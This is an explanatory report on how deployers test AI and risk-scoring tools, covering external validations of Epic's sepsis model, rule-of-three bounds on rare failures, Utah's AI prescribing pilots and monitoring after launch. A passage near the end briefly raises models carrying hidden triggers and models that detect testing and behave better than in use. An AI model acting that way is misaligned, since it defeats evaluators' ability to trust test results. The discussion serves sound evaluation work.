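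## What happened when hospitals tested proprietary tools on their own patients?

US hospitals were buying software that scores patients' risks long before they could buy a language model. Some have compared a vendor's scores with their own patients' outcomes and published the results. These studies are the longest record of deployers testing models they did not build.

A *risk score* is easier to test than a language model. It takes a fixed list of inputs from the electronic health record, such as age, temperature and blood results, so testers don't have to account for misspelt questions or follow-up conversations. It returns a number for the risk of one event, such as a fall or a transfer to intensive care. The record later shows whether the event happened, so a hospital can check tens of thousands of cases without asking pharmacists to mark answers. Even so, the hospitals' results often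 differed from the vendor's.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning would help. In 2018, Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a sepsis score that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

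In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Patel, Crusco and colleagues found Epic's accuracy figures for its sepsis model in a document that only Epic's customers can open. The document gives an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, from three sites. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. An early outside test, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), found the score moderately accurate at five hospitals and better than the warning system they already had.

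In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a larger test, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUC was 0.63, which *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* calls "substantially worse" than Epic's figure. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the score identified only 33% of the patients with sepsis at the alert threshold. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

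Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers explained that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. According to the researcher, Epic had relied on billing codes, which were too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

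Other hospitals' results varied widely. At nine hospitals in one network, the AUC ranged from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.72. At two county emergency departments in Houston, the alerts caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in the six hours before onset, according to Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) reported that published AUCs for this version ranged from 0.47, no better than chance, to 0.83, in line with the accuracy Epic had reported.

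### What an alert is worth when the condition is rare

The staff who answer the alerts care less about the AUC than about the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct. This value depends on the score's *sensitivity* (its true positive rate), its *specificity* (100% minus its false positive rate), and the condition's *prevalence* (the share of patients who have it).

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

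Suppose a sepsis score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital where 10% have sepsis | Hospital where 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

The score separates ill patients from the rest equally well at both hospitals. But staff at the second must answer about seven alerts to find one real case, compared with two at the first, and they may start to ignore the alerts.

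Two studies of Epic's sepsis score at the University of Michigan used the same threshold and found nearly the same AUC, 0.63 and 0.62. Patel and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 12% in the first and 8% in the second. Sepsis was more prevalent in the first (6.6% versus 4.9%), which explains part of the difference.

The same arithmetic applies to the patient portal. If 1% of questions involved a possible overdose, and the assistant flagged these with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

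### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a redesigned sepsis score in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the first version did poorly partly because it used antibiotics as an input and because Epic had trained it to predict nonclinical labels. Version 2 addresses these problems, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 at three sites.

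Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four large health systems, starting when each one switched it on. The study covered 227,091 encounters, and sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. All four systems had retrained the model on local data. The researchers compared the systems at the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
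|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Prevalence of sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores to check per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
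| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time, three of the four health systems had AUCs within or above the range Epic reported, and Michigan's was within 0.01 of it. Version 2 also outperformed version 1, which ran silently in the background, at all four systems. But 74% to 87% of the patients version 2 flagged did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

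Copying another hospital's settings is risky. A threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more of its cases, perhaps many more, if it had adopted Emory's threshold.

The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. Epic advises customers to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the score caught only about 42% of cases there (0.60 × 0.70).

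The study may also slightly overstate the model's performance. Staff were acting on its alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then help a case qualify as sepsis. This effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Why the same score does better in some places

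Sicker patients are harder to classify correctly. In the nine-hospital study, version 1 did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because signs of sepsis are hard to tell apart from those of other serious illnesses. Version 2 likewise had its lowest AUCs in Michigan and Oregon, where the study covered only large referral centres.

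Including patients who are not very ill can raise the AUC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters from the Mass General Brigham system, then ran it silently at the system's nine hospitals. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 encounters, but 68% of those were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

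The result also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used in Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across the definitions.

Definitions mattered just as much for Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment. IBM publicised agreement of up to 96% between Watson and a panel of specialists on lung cancer. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes a Korean study of colon cancer that found 49% agreement, or 66% if it also counted treatments Watson had listed only "for consideration". The results for the two cancers aren't directly comparable, but broadening the definition of agreement alone raised the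 Korean figure by 17 points.

Each patient receives dozens of scores, and the tester has to choose which ones to use. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 silently, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. They first used a common method that takes each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. They then checked, at every hour of the stay, how well the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

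The one-score method ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. It also makes the tool look more accurate because patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which left less time for false alarms. The hourly results are more realistic for a nurse who has to answer each alert as it arrives. Tests that counted every score at the other health systems gave better results, with AUCs of 0.84 for Dutta and colleagues and 0.75 to 0.85 for Wong and colleagues. Local training may explain some of the difference, but the methods also differed.

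Finally, some inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate without giving the doctor any new information. This may be one reason so many alerts in Houston came too late.

Testers can check for this by discarding every score after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. In the study by Wong and colleagues, discarding those scores lowered version 2's AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Sepsis was probably more common among the patients left in that comparison, so doctors' suspicions may not explain the whole drop.

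### Epic's other tools

The review by Patel and colleagues covers 22 outside studies of Epic's tools, with more than 2.3 million patients in total. The table leaves out one tool for which Epic reported no AUC.

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | Average AUC in outside tests | Range in outside tests | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 7 |
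| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 5 |
| Death within about a year (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | – | 1 |

Epic's figure was higher for every tool, though only by 0.01 for two of them. The variation between sites is a bigger problem for a buyer. For each tool with more than one study, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance, so a hospital can't assume its own results will be close to the average.

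Some of the gaps look worse than they are. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life score included only cancer patients, who are difficult to rank because they are all at high risk. In the third, which followed more than 215,000 older adults, the AUC was 0.82, so the gap from Epic's figure was 0.07 instead of 0.13. Similarly, the readmission tool's lowest result came from 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics outside hospital. However, Patel and colleagues caution that studies with poor results may be less likely to be published, which would make the averages too high.

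### Would the disclosed facts have predicted the shortfall?

A hospital considering version 1 could have found reasons for caution in what Epic had disclosed. The data came from only three health systems, though hundreds of hospitals would use the product. The data also ended in 2015, a year before the publication of the sepsis definition that most later tests used, so a hospital had reason to ask how Epic had labelled its cases. Published accounts still disagree on that. The Michigan researcher said Epic had used billing codes, while Ostermayer and colleagues say it used lactate levels.

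But a hospital could not have predicted an AUC of 0.63 from these facts, and might have found the 400,000 encounters reassuring. The facts also don't explain why results varied so much within one network, since all nine hospitals used a model built from the same data. Epic also developed version 2 at three health systems, and its reported AUC held up.

The list of inputs would have been more useful, because a hospital that saw antibiotics on it could have predicted that some alerts would arrive after the doctor had already acted, and could have tested for this. Only by testing could the hospital have learned how many of its own alerts would come too late. US regulators have since moved to drop the requirement that vendors disclose details such as these inputs.

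The Michigan test measured the shortfall but could not fully explain it. Researchers spent several more years comparing hospitals, definitions and time windows to find the causes.

### Which hospitals test

Many hospitals kept using version 1 after the 2021 study. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, on version 2 and more than 100 organisations still on version 1. Some of those still on version 1 may have tested it and been satisfied, since it had an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

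*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest published national figures on local testing, from a 2024 survey. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 71% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy on their own data, up from 63% in 2023. For bias, the share rose from 44% to 57%. Counting hospitals that had checked only some of their models raises the 2024 figures to 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. At another 15% of hospitals, the respondent didn't know whether the models had been tested for accuracy, although the survey asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

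| Type of hospital | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| At least 400 beds | 74% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| Uses the leading supplier of health records | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another supplier | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals were also the least likely to use predictive AI at all. The figures are self-reported, and about half of the surveyed hospitals responded. They also don't measure how good the tests were, so a hospital that calculated one AUC on a few hundred patients could give the same answer as one that ran a silent test for six months.

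Besides facing the cost, small hospitals may have too few cases to retrain or test a model. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining version 2, which could take a small hospital years to collect. Such a hospital may also see so few sepsis cases that its test result depends mostly on chance. Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their cases and that vendors supply ready-made tools for local testing. If neither is possible, they question whether the hospital should use the model.

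*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) examined whether hospitals checked most of their predictive models for accuracy, for bias, or after launch. About a third of the hospitals that used such models did none of the three, and 28% of that group already had generative AI in their health records in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that by 2025, 77% of all hospitals used generative AI and 32% had a chatbot for patients. Of the hospitals with a chatbot, 83% got it entirely from sources other than their health-record supplier.

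## How much testing does a high-stakes claim need, and what can testing not rule out?

The sepsis studies drew on tens of thousands of hospital stays, but the hospital with the patient portal will have only a few hundred graded answers, and the errors it fears most should be rare. If its pharmacists grade 500 answers and find none that could seriously harm a patient, the rate of such errors may still be well above zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate consistent with that result.

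### The limit after a clean test

If the model fails on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, a test of 500 cases would show no failures 0.7% of the time. At p = 0.1%, it would show none 61% of the time. Seeing no failures in 500 cases is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but very weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

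By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

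| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Where the portal would get that many |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Possible overdoses in two weeks of questions |
| 25 | 11% | A group of patients who write 5% of 500 questions |
| 100 | 3.0% | Three days of questions |
| 500 | 0.60% | Two weeks of questions |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | Twelve weeks of questions |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | More than two years of questions |

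To claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are dangerous, the hospital would need about 30,000 graded answers, none of them dangerous. After 500 graded answers with none dangerous, it can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 170. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures in use is the rate times the number of questions. At 13,000 questions a year, a rate of 0.60%, or about 1 in 170, would mean 78 dangerous answers.

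Published safety tests have the same weakness. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a model that responds harmfully to 1 request in 1,000 has a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Even the largest set in that review, with 2,100 requests, is too small to bring this chance below 5%.

A model also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure. For an 80% chance, its rate must be about 1 in 134,000. If the model fails once, the hospital can still support the claim, but it would need about 47,000 cases in total, because one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

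The tester should fix the number of cases in advance. Suppose a team needs 300 answers without a failure to support a claim that its system's failure rate is below 1%, and the true rate is exactly 1%. The system will pass the test about 5% of the time. If the team makes a useless change after each failed test and tries again with 300 new questions, it has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

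### Which cases to collect

The hospital can learn more from 500 test cases by choosing them well. In the earlier invented example, routine questions had a share of 90% and a severity of 1, interaction questions had a share of 9% and a severity of 10, and possible overdoses had a share of 1% and a severity of 200. A test in those proportions would include 450 routine questions, 45 interaction questions and 5 possible overdoses. Even if all 500 answers are right, multiplying the upper limit on each kind's error rate by its share and severity, then adding the results, gives an expected harm of up to 0.97 per question. Nearly all of that comes from the five overdose questions.

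The sum is smallest when the number of cases of each kind is proportional to √(share × severity). That means about 143 routine questions, 143 about interactions and 214 about possible overdoses. A clean result would then limit expected harm to about 0.065 per question, roughly 15 times lower for the same amount of grading. Adding three separate limits gives only a rough guide, but the advantage is too large to depend on the approximation. Collecting 214 real overdose questions through the portal would take more than a year and a half, so the hospital may have to search telephone records or ask other hospitals.

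### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, that they come from actual use, and that the graders are right.

Repeated answers to one question are not independent. If the model has never learned about a new safety warning, it will probably omit the warning every time. With m answers to each question and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the number of independent cases is roughly

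effective cases = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Ten answers to each of 300 questions make 3,000 answers. If ρ, the correlation between answers to the same question, is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 545 independent cases, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.55% instead of 0.10%. Asking several questions from one patient, or 50 questions about one drug, also reduces the effective number of independent cases.

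Asking each question only once may miss how much a model's answers vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, would refuse harmful requests, trying each request with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls randomness). A single try matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and it took three tries to reach 95%. To estimate an overall rate, the hospital learns more from new questions than from repeats. Repeats are most useful for questions where one bad answer would do the most damage.

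Missing kinds of cases distort the estimate more than correlated cases do. Suppose the pharmacists test only messages that name the drug, but 1% of real messages leave it out. If the model fails on every message that leaves it out, its overall failure rate could be just over 1%, about 100 times the limit in the table, even after 30,000 test cases without a failure.

Graders make mistakes too. If the pharmacists notice only 70% of dangerous answers, the limit after 500 apparently clean cases rises from 0.60% to about 0.85%. If none of them knows about a recent warning, they will miss every answer that omits it, and having them grade more answers won't help.

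Doctors' verdicts on AI prescriptions show how uncertain grading can be. Since early 2026, Utah has let Doctronic use AI to renew 191 common medicines for people who already take them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. In the remaining cases they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In all, 97% of the renewals had at least one physician's approval, so most of the apparent errors were disagreements between doctors. Graders who disagree on several cases in every hundred cannot verify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

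The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts missing refusals and gibberish. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but 14.1% of its answers lacked a refusal. A deployer who chooses the definition after seeing such results can make either model look better.

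### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Patients, who must be at least 18, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes.

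The stages in the table come from the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The last column gives the 95% upper limits, assuming nothing goes wrong.

| Stage | Physician review | Highest rate of serious adverse events that fits a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3.0%, for the AI and two physicians together |
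| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.60%, for the AI with later correction |
| Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Depends on how many patients there are and whether they report harm |

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

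If no adverse events occur in the first stage, that is weak evidence about the AI, since the physicians can stop a bad prescription. Their verdicts on the prescriptions are more informative. If they agree with 95 of 100, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. If physicians would disagree with a system 8% of the time, it has an 18% chance of passing. Physicians may also agree more readily if they see the AI's choice before making their own.

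The second stage is the first to test prescriptions that no doctor has checked in advance. If the 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 get such prescriptions, and the upper limit on the rate of serious events after a clean result is 0.75% instead of 0.60%. The limits for smaller groups are much higher. If 25 of the 500 patients have dark skin, on which inflammation can look different, the rate in that group could still be as high as 11% after a clean result.

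The second stage can last as little as eight weeks, which is too short to reveal every harm. If the AI can prescribe retinoids, a class of acne drugs that doctors generally avoid in pregnancy, any harm to a baby would appear months later. A patient whose rash is not acne may get a harmless cream and a late diagnosis, and the delay might never count as an adverse event.

In the third stage, each bad prescription has a 10% chance of landing in the sample. If the AI keeps making a mistake that causes no obvious side effect, an average of ten patients will get the wrong prescription before a physician reviews one. After 29 such prescriptions, there is a 95% chance that a physician has reviewed at least one.

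The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If those tests had found no failures, and the cases were independent and typical of the pilot's patients, they would put the failure rate below 0.03%, a far lower limit than the pilot can establish. But the adviser gave no error rate, and test cases may differ from the photographs that patients take at home.

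The pilot relies heavily on a task in which mistakes are mild. The AI handles only mild to moderate acne, and any drug that isn't topical goes to a clinician. A failure rate of 0.60% may be tolerable if failure usually means irritated skin, but would not be if it could mean an overdose. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, disclaims any state endorsement of the AI, and allows outside auditors to check the results using de-identified patient data.

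Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter thresholds. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system that barely meets them could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6% after the first stage and 1.6% after the second.

Agreement rates also give every disagreement equal weight, although fifty disagreements about whether to ask one more question may matter less than one about a dangerous drug. Doctronic rated each disagreement about its renewals by medical risk and rated none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

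### Why new questions without answers aren't enough

Grading is the expensive part of testing. The portal collects thousands of questions and the model's answers at no extra cost, so it would be convenient to estimate the model's accuracy from them without grading.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that a tester who lacks the correct answers for new cases cannot work out a model's accuracy on them without assumptions about how they differ from the old cases. This holds even if the tester has perfect knowledge of the old cases and their correct answers, and of how often each input occurs among the new ones. The tester can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy only if the assumptions leave a single possibility for the new cases' P(Y | X), the probability that each answer is correct for a given input.

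The proof compares two possible worlds with the same inputs but different correct answers. Suppose 10% of this month's questions ask whether a new painkiller is safe with a blood thinner, and the model always says yes. In one world the combination is safe, and the model is right on 95% of all questions. In the other it causes bleeding, and the model is right on 85%. The hospital sees the same questions, model answers and confidence levels in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate of accuracy in both. An estimate of 90% is off by 5 points either way, and any other estimate is further off in one of the worlds.

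Even if we know that the change is either a covariate shift (each input keeps its right answer) or a label shift (each outcome keeps its symptoms), we can't always work out the error rate from the inputs. Garg and colleagues use two overlapping bell curves to show that these shifts can produce identical inputs but different error rates. In this simpler example with invented numbers, a model flags a possible drug reaction whenever a patient reports dizziness. Each column describes 1,000 patients.

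| | Last year | This year, covariate shift | This year, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who report dizziness | 240 | 450 | 450 |
| Patients with a reaction | 200 | 329 | 500 |
| False alarms | 80 | 150 | 50 |
| Missed reactions | 40 | 29 | 100 |

This year, the hospital can see only the first row, which is the same for both kinds of shift. But if reactions have become more common, the model misses more than three times as many of them as it does under the other kind of shift.

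### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Practical estimators make an assumption and hope that it holds. Most use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) predicts a model's accuracy on new cases by comparing its average confidence on old and new ones. If the model got 92% of the graded questions right with an average confidence of 95%, and its confidence on new questions averages 88%, the simplest version of the method subtracts the 7-point drop in confidence from 92% and predicts 85% accuracy on the new questions.

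They tested the idea on image classifiers, whose accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points on sets of images gathered in new ways. Common measures of the difference between two sets of images did not reliably predict the fall. The change in the classifiers' confidence predicted it much better, cutting the prediction error by more than 46% on several of the hardest sets.

Garg and colleagues' method, *average thresholded confidence*, predicts a model's error rate using a confidence cut-off. Suppose the model got 80 of 1,000 graded questions wrong. The tester sets the cut-off so that 80 of the 1,000 answers fall below it, say at 0.62. If 150 of the next 1,000 answers fall below 0.62, the predicted error rate is 15%. Across several collections of images and other data, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

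These methods don't need the original training data, because they can start from graded cases from an earlier test. But they need a confidence score, and many commercial language models no longer return token probabilities. A free-text answer also has no single probability of being medically correct, because the model could word the same advice in many ways.

The larger problem is that a model can be confidently wrong. If guidance changes after the developer collected the training data, the model may give the outdated answer just as confidently, and both estimators will show no change. A hospital should still grade more answers when confidence falls, but it shouldn't grade fewer because confidence stays high.

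### What a small labelled sample restores

Testers who grade a random sample of the new cases don't need to assume anything about the shift. In the painkiller example, a random 100 of this month's questions would include about ten on the new combination, and a pharmacist who knew about the bleeding would notice the problem almost immediately. The rule of three applies to such a sample however much this month's questions differ from last month's.

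*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses a small sample to do more than measure accuracy. Its method builds on *conformal prediction*, which lets a model return several possible answers and guarantees how often the right one is among them.

Suppose the portal sorts messages into routine, same-day call and emergency. Pharmacists label 198 recent messages. The hospital uses half of them to train a small *audit model*, which predicts when the main model is likely to be wrong, and uses those predictions to adjust the main model's probabilities. For each of the other 99 messages, the hospital scores how badly the correct label fits the adjusted probabilities. It takes the 90th smallest score as its threshold. For a new message, it keeps every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

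The new message comes from the same population as the 99, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The correct label will therefore be among those kept at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the main model or the audit model is poor, although a poor model will often leave two or three labels in the set. The hospital could send a message marked "routine or emergency" straight to a nurse.

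However, the guarantee holds only on average. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that has memorised 90% of the population's cases and fails on all the others, but still achieves 90% coverage. Since emergencies make up only 1% of messages, the portal could mislabel all of them and still meet its target. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version with one guarantee for cases where the audit model expects the main model to do well, and another for cases where it expects the main model to do badly.

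Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, ask for the guarantee to hold within every category. They use another two-worlds argument to show that unlabelled cases can't provide this without the model returning needlessly large sets. They then work out how many labels are enough. For K categories, a tolerated miss rate of α in each, and an overall chance δ that the guarantee fails, the minimum per category for a useful threshold is

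labels ≥ log(δ / 2K) / log(1 − α)

With three categories and δ at 5%, the hospital needs 46 labelled emergencies to aim for a miss rate of 10%, and 477 to aim for 1%. If emergencies are 1% of messages and the pharmacists label them as they arrive, they will need to read about 4,600 messages for the 10% target and 47,700 for the 1% target. The 1% target would take more than three and a half years. These are minimums. A precise threshold needs more labels, about four times as many each time the hospital halves the error it will accept.

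A labelled sample also goes out of date. It describes the population from which it came, and next winter's patients may ask different questions.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A tester who has found some failures can estimate how likely the next case is to reveal a new kind. Statisticians call this probability the *missing mass*. A classic estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases tested. If 2,000 test questions have produced 22 kinds of failure, and 12 of those occurred only once, the chance that the next question will reveal a new kind is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

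*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. After each case, the tester updates an upper limit on the missing mass, and testing can end when the limit falls below a chosen threshold. The limits are designed to hold at every step with high probability, so repeated checking doesn't introduce the bias that comes from rerunning a test until it passes. An extension allows cheap, imperfect grading by a language model. Without assumptions, a limit set in advance could never be lower than 100%, because there could always be a huge number of failures that are each too rare to have appeared. The limit therefore has to depend on the failures observed.

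A low missing mass means that new kinds of failure are improbable, but they may still be severe. The estimate also applies only to cases like those in the test. A patient trying to trick the assistant into approving a dangerous dose will look for inputs that ordinary patients never write. In Doctronic's pilot, outside testers found potential weaknesses when they attacked the system, while the state judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Both findings can be true because the testers' attacks differ from what typical users write.

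A model may contain a hidden trigger, a particular input that changes its behaviour. Ordinary test cases will almost certainly miss the trigger unless someone thinks to try it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, so even a large sample with no failures could be misleading.

Since testing can't exclude these failures, the hospital should limit the damage they could do. It can bar the assistant from recommending any change of dose and add a simple filter that sends every message containing certain words to a nurse. If the assistant and the filter each miss 1% of overdoses, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 overdose in 10,000 will get past both. Testing each on about 300 overdose messages can support the 1% limit, while testing the 1-in-10,000 claim directly would take about 30,000. The smaller tests are enough only if the misses are unrelated,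 which is doubtful because a badly misspelt drug name could defeat both. The pharmacists should therefore look closely at any message that gets past one of the two.

### Continuing the test after launch

A staged release lets the hospital collect cases from actual use while limiting how many patients a hidden fault could affect. After 100 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3.0%, so opening the portal to another 500 questions risks about 15 failures. After 500 cases without a failure, the next 1,000 questions risk about six. The hospital can set the size of each stage by deciding in advance how many failures it would accept.

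Monitoring works best when it combines random and targeted review. Reviewing a random sample of messages gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, including failures that patients don't notice. The sample must include messages that the assistant treated as routine, because a missed overdose will be among them. Targeted review of complaints, overdose flags and unusual messages finds more failures for the same effort, but it can't show how common failures are.

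The size of the sample determines how long a problem can go unnoticed. If the failure rate jumps to 1% and the pharmacists review 100 random answers a month, they have a 37% chance of seeing no failures in the first month and about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first three. By then the portal will have answered more than 3,000 questions, more than 30 of them wrongly. Reviewing 300 answers a month would give the same chance of detection in one month instead of three.

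Together, these monthly samples can eventually support claims that no test before launch could. But if the supplier changes the model without notice, the hospital can no longer count the earlier cases.

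## Is the model in use the model that was tested?

Suppose the hospital finishes its tests in March and opens the portal in June. Its software requests the model by the same name both times, but the supplier can change almost any part of the running system without changing the name.

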